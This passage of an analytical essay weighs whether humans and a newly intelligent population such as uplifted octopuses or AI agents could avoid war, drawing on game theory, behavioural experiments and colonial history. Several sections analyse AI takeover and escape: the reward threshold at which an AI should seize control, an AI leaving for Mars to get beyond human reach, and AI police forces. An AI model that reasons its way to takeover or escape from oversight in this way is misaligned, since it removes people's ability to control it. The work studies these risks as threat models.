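Trade also requires each side to have something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that was better than humans at every task could gain by hiring them for minor work, because this would free its time for more valuable work. This stops being true if the AI runs short of something humans need to live, such as energy. It might then give up more by keeping humans alive than it gained from their work.

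People who doubt that a much stronger AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in a blog post that humans don't trade with ants because nobody can tell the ants what to do or what they would get for it. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning inside pipes or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and guesses that for $5 they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria. People can kill the ants and take back their crumbs, but they can't get this work by force. Being able to say "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden" would save both sides trouble.

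The prices are guesses, but the argument holds even if they are far off. It is weaker about what would happen once the two sides could talk, because people who can make the ants an offer can also threaten them. In Čapek's novel, humans and newts understand each other, and the British government still refuses to sell the newts land. Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger side may need another reason to pay, such as a law or the weaker side's ability to refuse.

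Grace adds that ants may lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. AI agents communicate very well but could have the same problem, since an agent started tomorrow may have no record of what another copy agreed to today. Grace also concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that humans would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. She expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while after AI becomes powerful.

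### Separate territory

Two populations that don't need the same places have less to fight about. Humans and octopuses could divide a coast by allowing fishing on only one side of a line. Dividing a city between humans and rats would be much harder. Frontier treaties between human groups are a precedent for this kind of arrangement.

A buffer zone, a strip that neither side enters, might keep the peace better than a boundary line because it would reduce chance encounters and give warning of an attack. In the earlier example of surprise attack, no deal could hold because each side had a 65% chance of winning if it struck first. If a buffer cut that chance to 60%, each side would expect 0.48 of the prize from attacking, and a narrow range of deals could hold. The buffer would fail if one side could cross it unseen, which octopuses would be good at.

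AI agents have no homeland, and they run on computers that humans own. Goldstein suggests giving them physical territory, partly to create focal points for limiting wars. Two states can agree to spare each other's cities because both have cities. AI systems may have neither cities nor civilians, so they would gain nothing from that agreement. But a territory full of data centres would be an easy target, and AI systems that understood this might prefer to stay scattered.

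Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, proposes a much larger separation. Machines don't need air or farmland, so an advanced AI could escape human control without having to defeat anyone, by gradually building its own industry elsewhere, for instance on Mars. For decades it would still need precision parts and equipment from Earth, which would give it a reason to cooperate.

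Potapov relates this to Saklakov's game but doesn't work out any numbers. The patient AI in the earlier example should take over if it would lose less than about 49 periods of reward by doing so. That threshold falls to about 31 periods if the AI could instead get beyond human reach after 50 periods, but only to about 48 if leaving would take 200. The prospect of leaving in the distant future therefore does little to keep the peace. Potapov expects the project to take from several decades to a century.

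The larger problem is that humans will soon be unable to stop a population that is leaving, which gives them the usual motive for preventive war. Potapov admits that humans may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove it won't exploit a chance to take over.

Distance does not remove the danger either. In *MAD with aliens?*, a study of whether hypothetical aliens would attack Earth, Korhonen (2013) calculates that a one-tonne spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would carry about twice the energy of the largest nuclear explosion. He thinks the ability to travel between stars could itself look like a threat, and he applies the same reasoning to a home world and its colonies. Machines on Mars would be much closer and their spacecraft much slower, but humans would know less about what the machines were building than if they had stayed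 on Earth.

### Restraint and the fear of retaliation

A side that could destroy the other might still convince its rival that it won't. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could do this. They are writing about rival states, not about humans and AI. They worry that other governments might start a preventive war if they believed American AI would soon threaten their countries' survival.

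The United States could send costly signals, which are actions that sacrifice enough to reveal its intentions or change its incentives. It could also give what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make the feared attack difficult or impossible for it to carry out. This has some precedent, since at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

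Signals of peaceful intent have two weaknesses. A country might give up a great deal to look peaceful if it expected to gain far more by attacking later. Its intentions might also change, either because new leaders take over or because the prospect of dominance tempts the current ones. Both weaknesses would be worse with a newly intelligent population. Octopuses that live about two years would have entirely new leaders about every two years. Developers can change an AI model's goals by retraining it, so a promise from this year's model may be little evidence of what next year's will do.

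Public promises work only if someone will punish the side that breaks them. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Voters would probably mind even less if a leader broke a promise to intelligent octopuses.

Restraint looks more promising when the frightened side is unsure of the danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 30% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival would put its overall risk of destruction at 7.5%. Signals that halved the 30% figure would bring the overall risk below 4%, which might be too low to justify a war. The same reasoning would apply to humans deciding whether to attack a population that was growing stronger.

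Deterrence relies on the other side's fear rather than its trust. In 1954 a study group of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. That war never happened, and Korhonen thinks fear of retaliation is a major reason no state has ever launched a preventive nuclear attack.

He writes that an attacker could escape retaliation only if it identified the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroyed the victim's ability to strike back, and had no third party to fear. If it were 95% sure of each condition, it would still face an 18.5% risk of being attacked in return. At 90%, the risk would be 34%. Nuclear strategists have treated the loss of ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia, so he suggests that threatening 1% to 10% of a civilisation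 might deter an attacker.

Survivors are part of the risk because they could rebuild their population. Korhonen says that 5,000 people growing by 1% a year could reach 7 billion in a little over 700 years, but it would take about 1,400. Many animals would recover much faster. A population that doubled every year would grow from 5,000 to about 5 million in ten years.

Korhonen also assumes that a civilisation with no reason to fear retaliation has little need to destroy anyone. That is plausible for star travellers with more resources than they can use, but much less so for populations that share land. People poison rats without fearing revenge, because the rats eat their grain. And if fear is the main motive for attack, a population is in most danger when it has begun to look threatening but can't yet retaliate reliably, so building a deterrent could provoke the war it was meant to prevent.

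Humans may need a deterrent too. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people. AIs might fear this less than an off-switch, because it wouldn't shut down systems that are already running.

### Policing one's own members

Trade and deterrence can both break down over a single crime. If an octopus drowns a diver, humans may not know whether it acted alone or on orders, and a reprisal against the nearest octopuses would give the others a reason to fight. James Fearon and David Laitin (1996) described an arrangement that prevents this between ethnic groups. Each group punishes its own offenders and the other group lets it, so neither has to treat a crime as an act of war.

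Even imperfect policing could make a large difference. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent groups, there was only about a 37% chance that all of them would keep a truce for a year. If the population punished 95% of offenders to humans' satisfaction, the chance of a year without an unresolved breach would rise to about 95%.

This works only if the population can find the offender and humans can check that the punishment was real. Humans must also punish people who attack members of the population, which would be hard while the law treats those members as property or wildlife. The right to sue that Salib and Goldstein propose would partly solve this problem. Punishment is also less effective against AI agents, because deleting one copy of a model that commits a crime leaves thousands of others that might do the same.

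Goldstein imagines AI systems setting up police forces and using cyberattacks to sanction disobedient systems. But these forces would exist to protect AI systems from rogue humans and other AIs. They would need some further reason to punish AIs on behalf of human victims, such as preserving profitable trade that a reprisal would interrupt. Goldstein also thinks the forces might grow until they could resist attacks from small states, so a police force strong enough to control other AIs might look to humans like an army.

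### Who can speak for the population

All four arrangements need a partner that can make agreements binding on its members. This is clearest for territory and policing, since someone has to accept the border and arrest offenders. A promise of restraint does little good if any faction can ignore it. Trade seems to need a representative least, because individual AIs could sign their own contracts. But an attack by one group of AIs could end trade for all the others, so the others would need some way to stop that group.

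Salib and Goldstein avoid much of this problem by treating all AIs as a single player. They suggest this may be realistic for the first human-level system, because millions of copies with identical goals that could coordinate would act as one decision-maker. Any copy could make a promise on behalf of the whole population, provided all the copies knew about it. Agents from rival companies, working for different customers, would not act as a single player in this way.

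In one of Goldstein's scenarios, humans set up a democratic government for AI systems to lower the chance of war. This government would give humans a negotiating partner they would otherwise lack, but it would also give the AI systems the organisation they would need to fight as a state.

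## Experiments and surveys on hostility to rivals and non-human minds

Models of war calculate what each side should do, given what it stands to win or lose. To find out what people actually do, psychologists and economists have let them attack each other's money in simple games. Surveys measure how people judge groups they dislike, and animals with minds as good as a human's. The games set humans against other humans, so they bear on octopuses or AI agents only by analogy, but researchers can use them to separate fear, greed and dislike, which are hard to tell apart in a real war.

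### Fear of being attacked

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, devised a game to study the fear behind pre-emptive attacks. Two players at separate computers each start with 1,500 yen. For 60 seconds, either can press a button that costs them 100 yen and the other player 1,000 yen. The first to press also disables the other's button. If neither presses, both keep their money, so an attacker must be acting out of fear or spite.

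To find out which, the researchers also ran a version in which only one player had a working button. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, a follow-up by the same team (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), reports that almost half the players attacked when both could strike, but only one of 26 did when the other player was harmless. Fear therefore seems to explain nearly all the attacks.

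The fear was justified, because a player with an even chance of pressing first should attack if the other is more than about 18% likely to attack, and the actual likelihood was close to 50%. Two players who meant each other no harm could therefore both have good reason to attack.

Mifune and colleagues repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan and made attacks less harmful. Each student had 1,000 yen (about $9), and an attack cost its target 500 yen. Under these rules, attacking earned more than waiting, on average, only if the other player was more than 33% likely to attack. Of the students, 19.3% attacked, and most of them were making a mistake. Against a typical opponent, waiting would have earned about 904 yen on average and attacking about 861. Thirty percent of men attacked, compared with 5% of women.

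The team also tested whether people are quicker to attack outsiders. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on this research, had expected people to attack their own group less often. The researchers divided the students into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. In this repeat, 19.3% attacked whether their opponent was an insider or an outsider. In the 2013 experiments, 32% attacked outsiders and 29% attacked insiders, too close to count as a real difference. With only 88 students facing each kind of opponent, the repeat could have missed a real difference of up to about 12 percentage points, but dislike of outsiders clearly wasn't the main reason for attacking.

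At least one repeat of the experiment has found more spite. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57% of players attacked when both could strike, and 32% attacked even when the other player couldn't, compared with one in 26 in the original experiment. The original therefore probably understated how many people will harm a harmless stranger. Some of these players may have misunderstood the game, though, since in another version that added a button for protecting one's own money, 11% of the players who faced no threat still pressed it.

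The blue button had a large effect on players who faced a threat. When it was available, only 13% of them attacked, 46% protected themselves, and the rest waited. This is encouraging for humans and a new population, as long as a purely defensive option exists. People who could keep a hospital running without AI agents, or close off a harbour with nets, might feel less need to attack first.

National rivalry made people less willing to stop attacking when they could protect themselves instead. In *War or Peace?*, Chinese, Japanese and American participants played against people from all three countries. Most switched from attacking to protecting themselves when they could, whatever their opponent's nationality, but more switched when facing a compatriot. Among 106 Chinese participants, 15% kept attacking Japanese opponents, and 24% of 99 Japanese participants kept attacking Chinese ones. A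 newly intelligent population would have no history of rivalry with humans at first, but it could develop one quickly.

Being weak may not protect the population. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, compared individuals with groups of three. The attack rate was highest when a group faced a single person. The researchers suggest this may be because one side's attack was more effective than the other's. This is one experiment, though, and they had expected the most attacks on groups, which people tend to find more frightening.

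### Attacking is harder to organise than defending

An attacker in the button game gains only safety, whereas real attackers often want what the other side has. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues studied attacks of that kind between teams in *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict* (2016). Three attackers face three defenders, and each player has 20 experimental euros to keep or spend on fighting. Whatever they spend is lost. If the attackers spend more in total than the defenders, they take all the money the defenders have left. Otherwise, everyone keeps what they didn't spend.

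De Dreu and colleagues ran 46 of these contests with 276 players. In the basic version, attackers spent about 7.7 euros each per round and defenders about 10.6. The attackers won 22.5% of the time, compared with about 32% if everyone had followed the game's equilibrium strategy. Attackers would have ended up with more money if they had never attacked, because a win brought each of them at most 20 euros, or 4.5 euros per round on average, less than they spent.

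The researchers then tried two ways of making the attackers more effective. Letting players fine their own teammates reduced the share of attackers who spent nothing from 23% to 13%, but the attackers won no more often. Letting teammates decide one after another, each seeing what the others had already spent, raised the attackers' success rate from 20% to 35%. The attackers were apparently held back more by poor coordination than by unwillingness to spend. They needed to spend heavily in the same round, which the defenders did without much help.

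De Dreu and colleagues report similar odds outside the laboratory. States that attacked to change the status quo won less than 30% of their conflicts, and hostile takeovers of companies succeeded about 40% of the time. The resemblance may be partly coincidence, because the game's success rate depends on its rules, which give ties to the defenders.

If humans tried to eradicate a new population, they would have the attackers' problem of coordinating, and would have to solve it across many governments. The population would have the defenders' advantage of fighting for its survival. If octopuses attacked humans instead, they would probably coordinate worse than the students in these games did. AI agents that can share plans in seconds might have almost none of this difficulty, so the attackers' low success rates in the games are not a reason to expect an AI attack to fail.

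In *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, attackers spent an average of 11.0 units when their own resources were unpredictable, up from 7.8 when they were predictable. Self-interest would explain a little over half of this increase, and the rest was extra aggression. A fishing town might therefore become more willing to attack its octopus neighbours after a few bad seasons, even if the octopuses hadn't caused them.

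All these players risked very little. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* used a two-person version of the contest in 51 countries, and each player started with money worth ten minutes of the country's average wage. Nobody could die, and most players would never learn who their opponent was. Larger stakes could make people more careful or more afraid, and the button game suggests that greater possible harm leads to more attacks.

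### Helping one's own side without harming the other

People who fight for their group may want to help it, to hurt the enemy, or both. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv designed a game in 2008 that separates these motives. Players can keep their money, spend it to help their own group, or spend it to help their group and harm the other one. Mifune and colleagues report that in most experiments with this game, the overwhelming majority of players who spent money chose to help without harming. In some experiments, players did more harm when they were under mental strain or when the other group couldn't retaliate.

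*Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression* tested whether hostility would appear once players had a cue that attacking outsiders would benefit their own group. Presenting the attack as theft did not produce this hostility. Mifune and colleagues conclude that people probably have no built-in urge to attack outsiders, and that real wars arise from disputes over resources or morals, or from a history of fighting.

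If they are right, humans wouldn't attack a new population simply because it was different. But the players in this game could always help their own side without hurting anyone, and people who share a coast with another species may not have that choice. Every fish that humans catch is one that the octopuses can't eat. Trade, separate territories and similar arrangements are ways to create the harmless option that the players already had.

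### Seeing a group as less than human

Dislike is easier to find when researchers ask about real groups. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) showed people a picture of an ape turning into a modern human in five steps and asked them to place various groups on a scale below it, from 0 (least evolved) to 100 (most evolved). The researchers used the gap between a person's rating of their own group and their rating of another group to measure what they call blatant dehumanisation.

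| People giving the ratings | Group they rated | Average points below their own group |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | Europeans | −0.4 |
| Americans | Mexican immigrants | 7.9 |
| Americans | Muslims | 14.0 |
| Britons, after two British Muslims murdered a soldier | Muslims | 21.0 |
| Non-Roma Hungarians | Roma | 29.0 |
| Americans | ISIS | 37.0 |

Individual ratings vary widely around the averages. Shortly after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Americans rated Arabs 15.6 points below Americans on average, but a minority held most of the open contempt. At least half rated Arabs no lower than Americans, and a quarter rated them at least 25 points lower.

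Violence seems to widen the gap between people's ratings of Americans and Arabs for a while. The gap was 10.8 points two months before the bombing and 10.1 points six months afterwards, though these figures come from separate samples rather than the same people over time. The gap widened after the bombing more because people rated Americans higher than because they rated Arabs lower. An attack by a new population might similarly make humans value each other more before it made them value the attackers less.

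People who dehumanised Arabs more also gave more support to drone strikes, torture and other harsh measures against terrorism. This doesn't prove that dehumanisation caused the support, because someone who already wants revenge may look for reasons to think the victims don't matter. A 1975 experiment by Bandura and others, which Kteily and colleagues describe, gives some evidence of a causal effect. People in it gave stronger electric shocks to groups that the experimenter had described in dehumanising terms.

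The weaker side in a conflict can also show this kind of hostility. Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. The two groups dehumanised each other to a similar, extreme degree, and in both groups dehumanisation was associated with hostility to the other side. A new population might come to despise humans in the same way, but only if its psychology resembled ours, and these surveys don't show that it would.

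The picture of the ape is a poor fit for a population that isn't human, because rating an octopus as less evolved towards humanity would be stating a biological fact, not an insult. The research suggests that an animal and a machine might face different kinds of rejection. Psychologists distinguish between denying people qualities that separate humans from animals, such as refinement, and denying them warmth and emotion, as if they were machines. Kteily and colleagues describe a study in which Italians denied Haitians the first set of qualities and Japanese people the second, and both attitudes were associated with less willingness to help earthquake victims.

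In a survey about ISIS, respondents who saw its members more as animals also tended to support drone strikes more. Seeing them as machines had no measurable link to that support once the researchers controlled for the other ratings. People might therefore show less open aggression toward AI agents than toward animals, while still giving them little help. This is a guess, because the respondents were judging other people rather than machines.

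### Valuing humans because they are human

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to that of a newly intelligent population. In one of six studies, they told 253 Americans about research that might one day raise the mental abilities of humans and chimpanzees. They then described pairs of individuals with the same deadly disease and asked which one people ought to save when there was only enough medicine for one. Some of the chimpanzees had human-level minds, and others were more intelligent than any ordinary human.

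| Who had the greater mental capacity | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Most people favored saving the human even when the human and the chimpanzee had equal minds, so species itself mattered. Intelligence also mattered, since support for saving the chimpanzee rose from 3% to 29% when it had the better mind. An uplifted population could gain sympathy as it became more intelligent, but it would also become more dangerous, and the study didn't test how people would respond to that danger.

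People may also refuse to believe that an animal is their equal. In a related study, Caviola and colleagues told 296 people that certain chimpanzees had exactly the same mental capacities as certain humans with cognitive impairments. They excluded 41 people, about 14%, who still rated the chimpanzees' minds lower, though including them didn't change the pattern of answers. In real life, such people would also vote on how to treat the new population.

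Further studies asked whom a non-human ought to save. Many participants thought that members of every species should put their own kind first, while some thought that humans were worth more no matter who was choosing. The first view is more generous to non-humans, because it allows an octopus to favour other octopuses. But people who hold it would also expect octopuses to put humans second, which is a reason to be wary of octopuses.

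These attitudes may not be fixed. *Becoming speciesist* compared children and adults in the United States and Spain, and found that the children were less likely than the adults to prioritize humans over monkeys. If people learn this preference as they grow up, a generation that grew up talking to intelligent animals might learn a weaker one.

Preferring humans is very different from wanting a war. Someone who gives the last dose of medicine to a human rather than a chimpanzee may feel no hostility toward the chimpanzee, and would perhaps have saved both with two doses. The preference would do more harm in a war, when generals had to decide how many octopus deaths to accept to save one soldier.

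### Support for eradication

None of these studies asked people whether they would support eradicating a newly intelligent population. The closest question came after the Boston bombing, when Kteily and colleagues asked roughly 345 Americans how far they agreed with a message, adapted from Twitter, that called for wiping every Muslim off the earth. The average answer was 1.52 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so at most 13% can have chosen 5 or higher, and the real share was probably smaller.

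Of the measures compared, dehumanisation best predicted agreement. People whose gap on the ape-to-human scale was about 25 points wider tended to give answers about 0.6 points higher. Even days after a terrorist attack, very few people openly endorsed killing a whole population of humans, and those who did tended to see its members as less than human. The taboo against such killing would protect octopuses less, since people already kill them for food. But agreeing with an angry message doesn't commit anyone to act, and some who agreed might have refused to support an actual campaign.

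If a large majority supported a ban on creating intelligent minds, whether animal or artificial, we could infer little about how many people would vote to destroy minds that already existed. A ban on breeding intelligent octopuses, for example, would not kill any octopuses, and a person could support it to spare the animals the pain that David Brin expected early uplift experiments to cause.

A survey could test support for war with a newly intelligent population by describing one that already lives alongside humans and varying what it has done, from nothing to a deadly attack. It would need to ask separately about containing, suppressing and eradicating the population. It should also tell people what they would lose under each choice, because support for eradication may fall once they know.

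## What happened when human groups met rivals on the same land

Human groups that met rivals on land they both needed risked their food, homes and lives, far more than the small sums that players risked for a few minutes in those experiments. Among these rivals, Neanderthals are the only other kind of human that researchers know in detail. They had lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago, and had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago. Both sides on the colonial frontiers of the nineteenth century were modern humans, but we know far more about those encounters from written records.

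### Living alongside Neanderthals

Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, estimated when this happened using DNA from people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany. Stretches of Neanderthal DNA get shorter as each generation reshuffles its chromosomes. Their length in the Ranis people suggested that the interbreeding had happened 56 to 98 generations earlier, or about 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. That places it between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. People with ancestry outside Africa still carry DNA from the same episode, and 2–3% of that ancestry is Neanderthal. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues (2024), in *Neanderthal ancestry through time*, examined more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes and also traced the vast majority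 of this DNA to a single period.

Modern humans don't appear to have conquered the Neanderthals quickly. The two overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years, or about 170 generations. One of the first modern human groups to arrive, at Ranis, had only about 300 breeding members and left no living descendants. Most other modern humans of that age whose DNA survives contributed little or nothing to later populations.

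There is little evidence that Neanderthals and modern humans killed each other. Injuries are fairly common on fossils from the period, but most had healed, according to *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene*. The best-known suspicious wound is on a rib of Shanidar 3, a Neanderthal from a cave in Iraqi Kurdistan. Churchill and colleagues concluded from experiments that a light projectile had caused it, and raised the possibility that a modern human was responsible. But according to *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, many scholars think he died before modern humans returned to the region. In *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual*, Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues (2026) describe another Neanderthal from the cave, with a round hole 15 millimetres wide in the shoulder blade. That person died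 70,000 to 75,000 years ago, more than 20,000 years before the two groups interbred.

Between 41,000 and 45,000 years ago, somebody butchered and ate Neanderthals in a cave at Goyet in Belgium. Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe*, identified at least six victims: four women or adolescent girls, a child and a newborn boy. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that the victims came from elsewhere. Random draws of six people from model populations produced this mix of sexes and ages less than 2% of the time, so the attackers had probably chosen their victims. Modern humans were in Europe by then, but the attackers may well have been a rival Neanderthal group, since Neanderthals ate other Neanderthals in several regions over a long period.

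Repeated fighting can leave much clearer traces, as at Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile valley from the end of the last Ice Age. *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* reports that of 41 people there with damaged bones, 25 had clear projectile marks, and several had both healed and fresh wounds. No known site from the time when modern humans and Neanderthals overlapped looks like this, but few Neanderthal skeletons survive, and most are incomplete. If modern humans had killed one Neanderthal in ten, and half of these killings had marked the bones, a sample of 20 fairly complete skeletons would still have a 36% chance of showing no such wound. The bones are therefore better evidence against constant slaughter than against occasional raids.

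The DNA evidence of interbreeding is oddly one-sided. All 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had Neanderthal ancestors only 4 to 10 generations back. But *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports no recent modern human ancestry in any of the 16 Neanderthals from roughly the species' last 10,000 years. Perhaps the children of mixed couples grew up mainly among modern humans, or only a few Neanderthal groups interbred with them. We can't tell from DNA whether the couples met through friendship or abduction.

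### Replacement without a war

Most explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance assume either that climate or disease killed them or that modern humans had some advantage in competing for the same food and shelter, such as a wider diet, better tools or language. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, showed that none of these causes is needed to explain the disappearance.

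In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of bands. At each step, one randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band, of either species, takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa can take the empty place instead. Neither species has any advantage, but the Neanderthals always disappear eventually. Chance can reduce either species to zero in Europe, but only modern humans can come back, because more of them keep arriving from Africa.

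Letting Neanderthals migrate into Africa didn't help them much. If Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe, Neanderthals took over both continents only about 10% of the time, even when equal numbers of bands moved in each direction. For Neanderthals to have even odds, each of their bands had to be 100 times as likely to migrate as a modern human band.

Kolodny and Feldman also checked whether chance would have worked fast enough. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, and the two species overlapped for 12,000 years, the model fits as long as each territory changed hands at least once every 500 years or so. An overlap of 5,000 years would require a change about every 200 years. Neither rate seems impossible for small bands of hunters.

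The model doesn't specify why a band dies out, so a massacre by the neighbours counts the same as a hard winter. It therefore shows that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being better fighters, but it doesn't show that they were peaceful. Kolodny and Feldman accept that the species probably differed in ways that mattered. But they argue that in populations of hundreds or thousands, chance could outweigh an advantage of 0.1% or even 1%.

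*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* argues that small Neanderthal populations could have died out from internal problems, such as inbreeding and bad luck, even if they never competed with modern humans. The new genomes weaken the case for inbreeding, though bad luck remains possible. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that harmful mutations had not built up over time, and that a Neanderthal woman from Goyet showed no sign of recent mating between close relatives.

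Another proposal is that modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes repeated waves of immigrants joining Neanderthal communities until little Neanderthal ancestry was left. If this had been common, some late Neanderthals should have had recent modern human ancestors, but none of the 16 sequenced so far did. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, simulated the spread of modern humans and could reproduce the pattern of Neanderthal ancestry across Europe only with strong barriers to interbreeding. But many of the 16 genomes come from Belgium and France, so absorption could have happened elsewhere.

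If humans shared land with a newly intelligent population, one could likewise replace the other without anyone deciding to go to war. In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the side with an outside source of newcomers can survive any number of local defeats. Octopuses from the open sea could repopulate any harbour that humans cleared, and AI agents could be restored from stored copies.

### Colonisers and the people whose land they took

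Colonisers treated Aboriginal Tasmanians, Native Californians and Māori as lesser. What happened to these societies is evidence of how people behave when they want land, have more power than its inhabitants and think that those inhabitants matter less. It is not evidence of the worth or abilities of the people attacked, who were as human as the colonisers. An octopus population might get the same treatment, but many people would need no propaganda to believe that it mattered less.

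### Tasmania

Britain founded a penal colony in Tasmania in 1803, when 3,000 to 10,000 Aboriginal people lived there in nine nations. The next year, soldiers shot several Aboriginal people hunting kangaroos near the settlement at Risdon. Over the following decades, seal hunters and whalers raided camps, killed the men and abducted women and girls. Sheep farmers took over the hunting grounds, and by 1830 wool had overtaken whale oil as Australia's most important export.

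These attacks and seizures led to the Black War, which lasted from the mid-1820s to 1832. Both sides fought mostly by ambush and raid. The war killed 219 colonists and between 600 and 900 Aboriginal people.

Some of the killing was part of a cycle of reprisals. Near Cape Grim, in the north-west, the abduction and rape of Aboriginal women probably set off the violence. Aboriginal men then raided a flock of sheep belonging to the Van Diemen's Land Company. In February 1828, four company workers ambushed people gathering food on a beach and are thought to have shot about 30 men. The colony's governor, George Arthur, did not hear about it for almost two years, and with delays that long he could do little to stop such massacres even if he wanted to.

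In October 1830, Arthur tried to end the war with the "Black Line", a human chain of some 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers who swept through the settled districts to capture Aboriginal people or drive them out. They captured two people in seven weeks.

George Augustus Robinson, a colonial official, finally cleared the island by negotiating with the remaining groups. He travelled to them with Aboriginal guides, including a young woman named Truganini. His persuasion worked partly because years of war had worn the groups down. The survivors surrendered, and the colony exiled them to Wybalenna, on an island off the coast. Two of the main leaders of the resistance, Montpelliatta and Tongerlongeter, died there in 1836 and 1837.

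The survivors were easier to remove because they could communicate. Intelligent octopuses might similarly escape every net but still lose their home because some of them agreed to guide a negotiator to the rest, a method that wouldn't work on rats.

Even this did not eradicate Aboriginal Tasmanians, who have many descendants today. People long wrongly described Truganini, who died in 1876, as the last of them.

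### California

In California the killing was on a larger scale, and governments helped pay for it. The historian Benjamin Madley estimated in *An American Genocide* that colonisers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Indigenous people from 1846 to 1873. Other estimates are much lower, ranging from at most 2,000 to about 4,500.

The Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 in roughly the same period. If Madley is right, direct killing accounts for about 8% to 13% of that fall. Disease caused much of the rest, but the colonisers were partly responsible for that too, because people driven off their land are more likely to starve and fall ill. Settlers also took between 10,000 and 27,000 people as forced labourers, several thousand of them children.

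In 1851 and 1852, the US Army pressed California's tribes to sign 18 treaties giving up their lands in exchange for reservations. California's representatives objected even to these terms, and the US Senate rejected the treaties and ordered them kept secret. The government took the land anyway. This was an extreme commitment problem, because the officials who signed the treaties could not bind their own government even at the start.

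Without an agreement, rivalry over land could end in massacre, as it did in Round Valley in northern California. Between 1856 and 1859, settlers and private militias killed more than 1,000 Yuki people and enslaved many others. Only about 300 survived. The settlers wanted the valley, and some also wanted bounties and captives as servants. California's government cooperated with them and provided money.

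US Army soldiers sent to the valley eventually stopped the killing. Outside force could therefore protect people when it was used for that purpose, although the Army also took part in massacres elsewhere in the state. In 1862, California's legislature revoked the law that had allowed settlers to kidnap Native Americans. Weak government is only part of the explanation, because the state was strong enough to fund militias but answered to the settlers who wanted the land.

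### New Zealand

Māori were much harder to displace. They had fought one another with muskets for decades before their wars with Britain. Many of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown in 1840, and when war began in 1845, Māori won one of the first battles, at Puketutu.

The treaty did not prevent later wars over land. In 1860, the colonial government tried to buy a block of land at Waitara from a minor chief, Te Teira, but a more senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, opposed the sale. The government went ahead anyway and fought an inconclusive year-long war over the land. Both sides had ways of making agreements, but they disagreed about who had the right to sell. An agreement with one group of octopuses or AI agents could fail for the same reason.

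Organising helped Māori but also made them a target. Several tribes had united under a Māori king, in a movement called the Kīngitanga, partly to stop members from selling land to settlers. The movement gave these tribes someone to speak for them, but colonial leaders saw it as a rival government. In 1863 they invaded its heartland, the Waikato, with about 14,000 troops against some 4,000 Māori. A new law then let them confiscate land from tribes they called rebels, and they took more than 1.2 million hectares. A government for AI systems, of the kind Goldstein imagines, might provoke the same reaction.

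The Kīngitanga lost the war but survived, withdrawing to a region that colonists came to call the King Country. Some Māori groups went on fighting. In 1868, Tītokowaru led a force of between 150 and 400 that attacked settlers and troops on confiscated land. Other Māori fought on the British side throughout, for various reasons. The Arawa, for example, had fallen out with their neighbours and needed an ally. A newly intelligent population might divide in the same way, and some members might prefer an alliance with humans to rule by their own kind.

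| | Tasmania, mid-1820s to 1832 | California, 1846–1873 | New Zealand, 1845–1872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indigenous people killed** | 600–900 | 9,492–16,094 by Madley's count | 2,154 |
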